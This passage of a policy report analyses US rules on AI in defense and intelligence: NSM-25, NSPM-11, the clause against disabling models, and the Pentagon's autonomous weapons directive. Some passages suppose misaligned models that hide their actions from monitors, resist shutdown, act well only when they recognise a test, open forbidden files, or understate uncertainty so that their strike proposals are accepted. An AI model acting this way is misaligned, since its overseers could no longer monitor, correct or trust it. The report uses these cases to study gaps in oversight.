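An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific application, but could not delegate the decision. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would add to the risk or obstruct critical operations, a test close to OMB's. The framework added a third ground for a waiver, that following the practice would cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

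Each waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it after an annual review. The framework set no limit on renewals. The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials", so the wording allowed an agency to leave out the privacy staff.

The officer had to report a waiver to agency leaders immediately, and to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Civilian agencies have 30 days to report a waiver to OMB. They also publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it, but the Pentagon, the DNI and other departments had to publish only a yearly total and the number still active. An outsider could have seen the number of waivers rise without learning whether agencies had skipped a training course or the testing of a targeting tool.

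Privacy officers also had to describe every waiver and its justification in their annual reports under a 2007 statute, subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods. Patel expected little from this because such reports had often been "sanitized".

No official could waive the nine prohibitions. An agency that wanted an exception would have needed an amendment to the framework or a new order from the president.

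### Inventory, training and accountability

Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year, including those under a waiver, and send the list to the national security adviser. Each entry gave the use's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks. Unlike the civilian inventory, the list was not for publication.

The framework also required each agency to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board within 60 days. Each board included officials responsible for technology, security, privacy, law, budget and the agency's main mission. Within 270 days, departments had to update their data policies to cover subjects including standards for auditing AI and guidelines for mission-critical automated decisions.

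Training was for everyone involved, including developers, operators, the supervisors who decide on deployment and the people who read AI output. Agencies had to name who assesses each kind of risk, set up ways to hold staff accountable, investigate reports of misuse and update whistleblower protections. An oversight official, usually the privacy and civil liberties officer, had to report to the agency head at least once a year and publish as much of the report as secrecy allowed.

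### The three national-security uses

The rules for AI summaries of intercepted messages depended on how the agency used them. If an analyst read the summary, checked it against the messages and then wrote a report, the use might well not have been high-impact. If the agency circulated the model's analysis without human work, it had to warn readers and follow all the minimum practices. The practices also applied if the summaries significantly influenced a decision to put someone on a terrorist watchlist. In any of these cases, it would have been hard to notice that the model had left out important messages unless someone sampled the originals, which the framework did not specifically require.

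The high-impact list did not include tools that propose strike targets, except those that identify people in real time by biometrics alone. The item that imported OMB's civilian list would rarely have covered them, since most strikes take place abroad against people who are not US persons. The general definition should still have covered a targeting tool, because a strike plainly creates risks to safety and human rights. But an agency could have argued that the definition did not apply because the principal basis for the strike was the officer's judgment, not the model's proposal. The rule on casualty estimates was harder to avoid. If the same tool estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, the Pentagon had to test it rigorously and put trained staff in charge of the estimates, and no chief AI officer could waive those requirements.

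For the armed drone, the framework deferred to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and added no practices of its own.

### The AI Safety Institute and misaligned behavior

NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department's standards agency (NIST), the government's main contact with frontier developers. The institute was to lead voluntary tests of models before and after public release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other risks. Within 180 days it was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Those tests had to measure whether a model could do the following:

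- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities

The institute had to give its findings to the developer and the national security adviser, and report to the president every year. The NSA was to build classified tests of hacking ability. The Department of Energy was to test for nuclear and radiological risks, with a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

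In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz write that Biden's approach sent frontier-model testing through NIST on a voluntary basis, which is accurate for tests tied to public release. But NSM-25 expressly kept NIST out of evaluating AI for the government's own national-security use and left that to the agency that planned to use the model. For example, the Pentagon was responsible for testing any frontier model it wanted to use to propose targets.

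The institute's test for autonomous malicious behavior came closest to testing for misalignment, but it measured only ability. A model that can carry out an attack unaided may have no tendency to do so unasked, so the test does not show whether a model has that tendency.

NSM-25's definition of AI safety includes protection against "unintended behavior" by models, but the duties that follow barely address such behavior. Agencies had to monitor and reduce nine kinds of risk: physical danger, privacy harms, discrimination, misuse by operators who do not understand a system, lack of transparency, lack of accountability, leaks of training data, poor performance, and deliberate manipulation by adversaries. The memorandum attributes poor performance to inadequate training, use outside a model's purpose, or bad integration into people's work, a description that does not cover a capable model pursuing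 the wrong aim.

No public provision of either document required national-security agencies to test for deception, resistance to shutdown or loss of human control. The entry on self-rewriting malicious software touched on loss of control, but it required only the ordinary practices. OMB's civilian memorandum had gone slightly further. It encouraged agencies to ask vendors for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the risks to be tested included "deceptive" outputs. The framework encouraged national-security agencies to borrow practices from OMB, so they could have adopted this one.

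Some of the general duties might still have caught misaligned behavior. An operator who noticed a model opening files it did not need could report the use as anomalous, and an assessor could include hidden aims among the "possible failure modes" that agencies had to consider. Both depended on agency staff knowing what to look for. NSM-25 did direct the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to prioritize safety research, and suggested interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as one subject.

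### What agencies did before the rescission

Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and boards by December 23, 2024, four weeks before Biden left office. The main safety deadlines came later. Agencies had to start the minimum practices and issue their own guidance by April 22, 2025, and finish their data policies and first progress reports by July 21. When the memorandum appeared, CSIS pointed out that the next president would be responsible for carrying out much of it.

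Trump left NSM-25 in place for more than sixteen months after he returned to office, but his administration doesn't seem to have given it much weight. OMB's April 2025 memorandum omitted the framework from its list of national-security policies in the same month the minimum practices were due.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far agencies complied, because the inventories and waiver reports went to the national security adviser. OMB's omission is not evidence that the Pentagon or the NSA ignored the rules, and both had older policies on responsible AI that overlapped with them. The claim that the rules slowed agencies down is also hard to check. NSPM-11 says that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy", but names no project that the framework delayed.

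### Critics and officials

Civil liberties groups objected mainly that agencies would police themselves. Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*, reported this complaint from the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology on the day the memorandum was released. Before the memorandum, civil-society groups had warned in a July 2024 letter, published by the Brennan Center (2024), that the public knew little about the AI already in use.

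Toomey noted that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Patel doubted that the internal offices could provide enough oversight on their own. She wrote that two such offices at the Department of Homeland Security had failed to stop the department from profiling people by religion and compiling intelligence reports on journalists, because the offices had weak powers and little support from leaders. She also pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether a program came under the framework or OMB's rules, so they did not know which safeguards an agency was supposed to follow.

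Brianna Rosen, who had worked at the White House National Security Council, objected that intelligence agencies would both run the waiver process and judge their own compliance. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the council, observed that NSM-25 required several reports to the president or the national security adviser but none to Congress. She proposed that officials from several agencies review high-impact operations together, as they reportedly do for targeted killings. This would have kept secrets inside the government while giving the decision to people who were not responsible for the project, which makes it one of the more practical suggestions.

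The officials who presented the memorandum defended it chiefly as a way to speed up adoption. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the day before the release, one of them said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the law and policy allow. CSIS found this plausible, since government staff often avoid new tools for fear of breaking a rule they do not know about. When a reporter asked about AI targeting that the military was already using in the Middle East, the officials referred to the framework, the autonomous weapons directive and an international declaration on military AI. Another reporter asked about false answers from commercial models. The officials replied that agencies must accredit any system before using it on a national-security network, that they would begin with pilots, and that the White House would keep updating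 the framework as problems arose.

These answers came before the critics had read the documents, and none dealt with outside oversight. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, later offered a more direct defense of internal control. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that he helped write the Biden-era policies. He argues that military AI should be governed by keeping humans responsible and accountable through the chain of command. His argument is persuasive for a strike, where an identifiable commander gives the order and an investigation can follow, but much less so for a secret watchlist, because people who never learn that a model flagged them cannot complain.

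Others worried that the rules might be too strict. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, warned that China would not respect American limits and urged continual review of the prohibited and high-impact lists so that they would not block useful applications.

Patel also warned that the documents might not survive a change of administration. Both rested on the president's authority, and the framework stated that it created no right enforceable in court, so Trump could withdraw them without asking Congress. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that his replacement memorandum contained no comparable list of prohibited uses or minimum practices.

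## The June 2026 memorandum that replaced the 2024 rules

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It is now the main US policy on AI in defense and intelligence. It withdrew Biden's rules immediately but left agencies to write most of the replacements over the following months.

NSPM-11's general principles apply beyond national security systems to the "national security enterprise", which the White House defines as the Pentagon, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses such systems or serves "a national security role". The Pentagon's payroll assistant therefore comes under both these principles and OMB's civilian rules, even on an unclassified network. The principles also cover AI that the CIA runs outside any national security system, which the 2024 framework did not. But the detailed policy that NSPM-11 orders applies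 only to AI inside national security systems, so intelligence agencies still have no mandatory minimum practices for their other AI.

### The four pillars

The principles fall under four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means agencies must look for missions where AI could help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Adaptation means they should use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and customize it or build their own where a commercial product would be insecure or unsuited to the mission.

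The assurance pillar contains most of the safety requirements. Agencies must test the AI they adopt, ensure that it is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and make sure that no company can disable it. The accountability pillar prohibits agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping to these limits.

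In the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum, the administration said it replaced NSM-25 because those rules had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The claim about vendors is hard to reconcile with the fact sheet's own report that in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) attributed the memorandum to a growing view in the White House that agencies were adopting frontier models too slowly while rivals such as China tried to copy them.

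### How far the definitions cover a misaligned model

NSPM-11 defines the four qualities that AI must have. The table shows how the definitions apply to the kinds of misaligned behavior an agency might encounter.

| Quality | Definition | Behavior it would cover | Behavior it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Leaving out messages that an analyst asked it to summarize | Giving a correct answer after opening forbidden files |
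| Robustness | It maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Working well in tests and badly in the field | Pursuing the wrong aim with equal skill everywhere |
| Steerability | Someone can "shape the internal behavior" of the system toward given objectives | Pursuing an aim that nobody gave it | Pursuing the right aim by unauthorized methods |
| Controllability | Someone can monitor its "operation and outcomes" and correct it | Resisting a shutdown | Hiding what it does from the people monitoring it |

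Reliability and robustness are ordinary engineering terms, and both depend on what the agency asked for. Steerability is much closer to the problem of misalignment, because it concerns the objectives a model pursues. The word "internal" also suggests more than checking outputs. Controllability matters most once something has gone wrong. A model that concealed its actions would technically fail the definition, but the agency might not find out.

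These two definitions deal with misalignment more directly than anything in OMB's civilian rules or the public rules of 2024. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks "rogue behavior" by advanced models that had got around their programmers' limits helped change the administration's approach. But the duty attached to the definitions is weak. Agencies must ensure that AI is "designed to be" steerable and controllable, and an agency could try to comply by collecting a developer's description of its training methods. NSPM-11 does not set a minimum standard for either quality or require an official to certify that a model has it.

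The testing requirement has a similar gap. Testing and other measures must assure a system's "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability". Of the four qualities in the table, only reliability is on that list. An agency could therefore test a model thoroughly for leaks, outages and wrong answers without testing whether people can steer or stop it.

NSPM-11 also tells agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities, which is sensible because methods for checking a model's aims are still immature. It defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from unintentional "performance degradation" and technical malfunctions, but the public text never uses the term again, so no agency has to set up such a response. The definition would also fit a misaligned model poorly, since a model can perform well while doing something nobody authorized.

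### What lapsed on June 5

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing the guidance. The phrase almost certainly covers the 2024 framework, which NSM-25 ordered. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers the rules each agency wrote for itself under the framework. A separate clause requires agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance is out, which suggests those policies stay in force until then. An agency that wanted to drop them sooner could still argue that they were "associated guidance".

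Six of the framework's nine prohibitions have no specific successor in NSPM-11's public text:

- inferring emotions
- inferring religion, ethnicity and similar traits from biometrics alone
- estimating civilian casualties with poorly tested systems
- making final immigration decisions
- circulating AI-only intelligence reports without a warning
- removing the human from nuclear decisions

General duties cover parts of this list. For example, an agency must still test a tool that estimates casualties, but NSPM-11 does not require trained staff to oversee the estimates. An immigration tool outside a national security system may also come under OMB's rules.

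NSPM-11 partly replaces the other three prohibitions. Its ban on censoring speech is in one way stronger than the old ban on suppressing speech, which covered only unlawful suppression. NSPM-11 has no specific rule on the right to a lawyer or on discrimination, so those depend on the general duty to follow the Constitution. The ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights has become a ban on surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", so an agency with a legal basis for watching a protester would not violate it.

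The framework's high-impact list, minimum practices and public waiver totals also lapsed. A national-security agency that began using a new frontier model in July 2026 had to follow the four pillars, its own policies and any applicable statute, but there was no government-wide list of steps it had to complete first.

### The policy due from CNSS and OMB

Section 3(c) could fill much of that gap. It gave CNSS and OMB's director 90 days to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy should "maximize consistency" with the rules for other systems, including M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate".

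M-25-21 would still exclude national security systems, but a policy that copied most of it would considerably narrow the exemption in practice. Pentagon and intelligence staff would again have to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI. If CNSS also adopted M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses unchanged, those practices would apply to the armed drone.

The "principal basis" test could still exclude the proposals for strike targets, as it might have under the 2024 framework. A consistent policy would therefore adopt the civilian rules' biggest loophole along with their safeguards. It would also not restore the list of prohibited uses, because M-25-21 has no such list.

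"To the extent appropriate" leaves CNSS and OMB a great deal of discretion. By contrast, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the cybersecurity memorandum that Trump signed a week later, requires every national security system to meet or exceed the civilian government's cybersecurity standards unless CNSS provides otherwise. Section 3(c) sets no such default for AI, so the drafters could omit a civilian safeguard simply by not mentioning it. They must also follow the four pillars, including the order to remove unnecessary barriers.

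The choice of drafters may influence the result. On CNSS, the Pentagon, the DNI and OMB each act through a chief information officer, and the NSA acts through its deputy national manager. These officials know a great deal about securing networks. The officials who may propose advisers include the attorney general and the president's science adviser but no one from a privacy or civil liberties office, although CNSS can add others.

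It is also unclear how binding the policy would be. A CNSS directive would carry more weight than advice, but NSPM-12 prohibits measures under it that "impede the conduct or support" of Pentagon or intelligence activities. If CNSS used its NSPM-12 powers to enforce the AI policy, an agency could try to invoke that prohibition when a test threatened to delay an operation.

### The joint risk strategy and the test methods

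Section 5 orders two further products that might deal with misalignment. The DNI, the secretary of defense and the director of the NSA must write a joint strategy for "AI risk management and assurance", with guidance on carrying it out. The strategy's task is narrower than its title suggests. It is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the country's most critical AI systems by setting "baseline AI security practices".

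Like the older cybersecurity rules, such practices should protect a model from theft and tampering, but they don't have to address a model that slants its summaries because of how it was originally trained. The drafters could include that risk under "risk management", though the stated purpose doesn't require it.

The other product is a set of standard test and evaluation methods, which the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the DNI must submit to the White House. It is the more promising of the two because common methods would let one agency use another's results, and because they must cover "sustainment", which should include checks after a system enters service. The text does not specify what the methods should measure. They could include tests for deception, or for whether a model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved, but they could just as easily consist of accuracy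 scores and security scans.

Section 5 also doesn't order agencies to use the methods once they exist. The methods might have their main effect through contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies will turn the four pillars into contract requirements. A developer might then have to pass a standard test before it could sell a model to any of them.

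### The deadlines and what followed

NSPM-11 set deadlines of 90 days, which ended on September 3, 2026, and 120 days, which ended on October 3.

| Product | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Status in early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Update of the autonomous weapons directive | Secretary of defense | September 3 | No public record |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | CNSS and OMB | September 3 | No public record |
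| Classified annex | Not stated | September 3 | Contents secret; no public record that it was issued |
| Roadmap for computing power and an AI test range | OMB and the president's science adviser | September 3 | Unconfirmed |
| Faster procurement of new models | Pentagon and intelligence agencies | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
| Partnerships with companies to protect models | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI and NSA | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
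| Exchanges for sharing data and models | Pentagon, Energy Department, DNI and NSA | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
| Reserve of outside AI experts | OPM | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
| Training curriculum | Pentagon and DNI | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
| Joint risk strategy | Pentagon, DNI and NSA | October 3 | Unconfirmed |
| Standard test methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and DNI | October 3 | Unconfirmed |

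A product with no public record is not necessarily late. NSPM-12 requires CNSS to keep its guidance on a portal open to everyone who owns or operates a national security system, so officials may be following an AI policy that outsiders cannot see. It is also quite possible that CNSS missed the deadline. NSPM-12 reorganized the committee a week after the committee received the AI task, and gave it until September 10 to review every policy it had issued.

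Secrecy is better justified for NSPM-11's classified annex. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* noted in June that the annex's contents are not public, by design. NSM-25, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also had a classified annex. The new annex might contain strict rules on misaligned models or none at all. NSPM-11 provides, however, for publishing the joint strategy and the test methods after a White House review, though the test methods only "where appropriate".

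On October 5, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the DNI, would also take charge of AI policy at the White House. Clayton leads a new task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should be due in early February 2027. As DNI, Clayton shares responsibility for producing the joint strategy and the test methods, and now also has a senior role in the White House, which reviews them.

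### The clause against disabling a model

The most contested part of NSPM-11 concerns what a company can do to a model after selling it. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

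The words about approval could grammatically apply to all three actions or only to modification. In its fact sheet, the White House applied them to all three, so a company could disable a system with prior approval. If they apply only to modification, a company could not keep an emergency shut-off even if the government wanted it to have one.

The clause also targets the capability to interfere, which is harder to control than interference itself. A contract can forbid a developer to turn off a model and penalize it for doing so, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still turn it off. To remove that capability, the Pentagon would need a copy of the model on computers that the developer cannot reach.

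To enforce these rules, NSPM-11 requires agencies to terminate, as far as the law allows, their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. This includes work that such a company does as a subcontractor. Agencies can terminate for default, when the contractor has failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which doesn't require the government to show fault.

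An agency head can set up a waiver process to keep such a company for up to a year, for reasons such as an urgent operation or the testing of its models. The agency head must personally report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense connected this provision to the NSA's use of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. This is the only waiver in the public text, and it differs from the 2024 waivers, which let an agency skip a safety practice.

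Commentators generally saw the clause and the threat as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. Klare and Crowell & Moring both read the termination rule as covering companies that restrict how the government uses their products. The text is less definite, because no pillar expressly forbids a usage policy, and a written limit enables a company to prevent a use only if the company can also cut off access or train the model to refuse. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause".

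### A developer finds a dangerous fault

Suppose the Pentagon uses a frontier model on its secret network to propose strike targets. While studying the public version, the developer finds that the model sometimes understates its uncertainty, apparently because users then accept more of its proposals. This unintended behavior is misalignment, and in a targeting tool it could kill civilians.

The developer can repair or withdraw the public version the same day, because the clause protects only systems that government personnel depend on for their missions. It cannot do the same for the Pentagon's version, because retraining the model to remove the fault would be a material modification, which needs approval, and withdrawing the model would disable the system. If the Pentagon holds its own copy, the developer may have no technical means of doing either and can only send a warning.

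NSPM-11 doesn't describe what should happen next. It doesn't require the developer to report the fault, name an official to receive the warning, set a deadline for an answer or make an exception for emergencies. The Pentagon could accept the repair, stop using the model, restrict it to less dangerous work or carry on as before.

The Pentagon would have good reasons not to install the new version at once. A retrained model can fail in new ways, and staff would need to test it with the software it connects to. A commander might also judge that losing the tool during an operation would put troops at greater risk than keeping it. Other parts of NSPM-11 should make it easier to stop using the faulty model, since agencies are supposed to have models from several vendors and could switch. But another vendor's model might have the same fault, and no rule requires the Pentagon to check.

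If the Pentagon refused or did not reply, a developer that disabled the model anyway would breach any contract that contained the clause. One such act would probably not be a repeated pattern of conduct, so NSPM-11 would not require termination. But the government could usually still end the contract for convenience, and a developer that foresaw this might hesitate to press its warning.

The argument for leaving the final decision with the government is strong. A company doesn't know what an operation involves, and an employee or hacker who could shut down a targeting tool remotely would seriously endanger troops. But the developer probably understands a fault best, and the official with the power to act on it has no stated duty to do so. A contract could correct this without letting the company shut the tool off. It could require the developer to report dangerous faults within hours, and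 require the Pentagon to suspend the affected use until it decided what to do, unless a senior official accepted the risk in writing. Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, told Breaking Defense that the effect of the memorandum "depends on the contract you write".

### Guardrails removed, or continuity

Four days after the signing, EPIC argued that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to rights and gives agencies little information on how to protect them. It also objected that the text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens in the United States. EPIC is right about the law, but the wording probably has little practical effect, because a memorandum cannot repeal a statute and NSPM-11 elsewhere requires all use of AI to respect the Constitution. The wording might still lead a commander to take less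 care with a permanent resident's data.

Nguyen and Horowitz were more favorable in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz saw "more continuity than change" in the policies that affect agencies, especially in the reliance on the chain of command. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that NSPM-11 was not a "dramatic break" and emphasized the right things about testing and control. But he warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

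These judgments are compatible with EPIC's, because the former officials were mostly comparing principles and EPIC was comparing procedures. Both presidents wanted accountable commanders and tested systems, but only Biden's framework specified which uses were prohibited and which steps agencies had to complete. EPIC did not discuss section 3(c) in its post, and that section could restore many of those steps. But EPIC's criticism has become harder to rebut since the September deadline passed without a published policy.

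Nguyen described the approach of NSPM-11 as "assured intelligence" rather than deregulation or acceleration. The government depends on models it did not build, so it uses contracts and its own testing to make them trustworthy. In his reading, the memorandum requires AI that agencies test before deployment, monitor in use and can cut off when it goes wrong. That would be a good standard, but it is stricter than the text, which requires controllable design but does not require anyone to monitor a model continuously. He also expected independent evaluation, but the public text assigns the Pentagon, the NSA and the DNI to write the test methods, and their own agencies use the models.

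Other commentators disagreed about the memorandum's general direction. Klare saw it as more cautious than Trump's earlier AI policies, citing its demand for rigorous testing. That comparison holds for Trump's 2025 orders, but the 2024 framework had already required testing, in more detail. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, described a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Rocco welcomed the updated military policies and the plans to recruit technical talent.

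Horowitz's main reservation was that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubted that many people expected this of the Trump administration. Nguyen thought NSPM-11 had settled who controls a deployed model, but not whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what it may lawfully do. He wanted Congress to decide, by writing the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the assurance rules into statute and by funding independent evaluation.

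## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known safety rule the US military has written for itself. It sets the conditions for building and using weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human help. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, eight years before Executive Order 13960 set principles for civilian AI. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, reissued it on January 25, 2023.

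The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war and military orders allow. OMB's civilian rules exclude armed drones, so this directive is the main rule on AI in those drones.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 rewrite, called it "not a major policy change" and said it prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24. The additions included ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to help officials through the process, according to Breaking Defense.

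### Three categories of weapon

| Category | Definition | An armed drone in this category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | An officer picks out a truck on a screen, and the drone follows and hits it |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | The drone picks the truck, and an officer watching has time to abort |
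| Autonomous | Once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | The drone searches an area alone and attacks the trucks it identifies as military |

Autonomous weapons, which include operator-supervised ones, differ from semi-autonomous weapons mainly in who selects the target. An operator must select the target for a semi-autonomous drone, but the drone can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and control when it fires. The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model.

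That line is hard to apply in a moving battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

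The definitions also mix ability with intention. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because of how people choose to use it.

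Suppose the Pentagon put a frontier model in a drone and instructed the model to attack only targets that an officer had selected. The drone would probably count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from senior review, the directive's closest scrutiny, even if the model could choose targets itself. The exemption would then depend on an instruction that a misaligned model might not follow.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

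The directive requires designers to ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the phrase requires human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A human does not have to approve each shot. For example, a commander could study an area, conclude that only enemy radars are operating there, and send an autonomous drone to hunt them for two hours. The drone would select each radar, but the commander would have judged that force was justified.

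Pentagon officials sometimes describe a policy stricter than the directive's text. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and its definition of an autonomous weapon would be pointless if it did. The official may have been describing actual practice. Just Security knew of no report that the US had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no direct denial from the Pentagon.

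The US government has defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and situations. That is reasonable for a ship under attack by dozens of missiles, whose crew could not approve every interception in time. But the flexibility makes it hard for anyone outside the chain of command to show that a given level of judgment was too low. The directive's more concrete requirements help a little. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Operators must also have clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

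### The senior review

Autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials unless they belong to an exempt category. Program staff first decide which category a weapon is in, and can ask the working group for advice. If the weapon needs review, all three officials in each round must approve it.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
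| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Tests and training have demonstrated it |
| Risk to bystanders | The design and plan for use account for it | Assessed through testing for unintended engagements |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Results are adequate, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
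| Ethics | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended to be autonomous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment and not people
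- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as electronic jamming

These weapons still need testing, legal review and the usual approvals for buying weapons. A commander who wants to use one outside its exempt role must get senior approval first. A variant of an approved weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected surroundings differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

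Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### Testing for behavior nobody intended

On paper, the directive deals with misaligned behavior more directly than the civilian rules or the 2024 framework. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". For weapons that go through senior review, engineers must also show that they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct "unintended system behaviors" they find later. These requirements would apply to a drone whose model had learned to pursue the wrong aim, whatever the cause.

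The directive's testing methods suit older software better than a frontier model. After a change, testers look for new "operating states" and test the weapon's behavior in each one. That works for an interceptor that searches, tracks and fires in a fixed sequence. A general-purpose model's behavior can vary with the wording of an instruction, and testers can't list every possible state. A model might also behave well in a test because it has recognized that it is being tested.

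Frequent model updates are another problem. AI companies release new models several times a year, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt the most advanced ones without delay. Replacing the model in an autonomous drone would probably count as a substantial change to its algorithms, which should require a new senior review. Officials could avoid repeated reviews by broadening the original approval, but they would then be approving models that don't exist yet.

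Testing also needs staff. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing and approves the test plans for major programs. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Waivers and reports to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the military must still test the weapon and review its legality, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it has done so properly.

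Congress has added a reporting duty in each of three annual defense acts:

- Section 251 of the 2024 act requires the secretary of defense to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.
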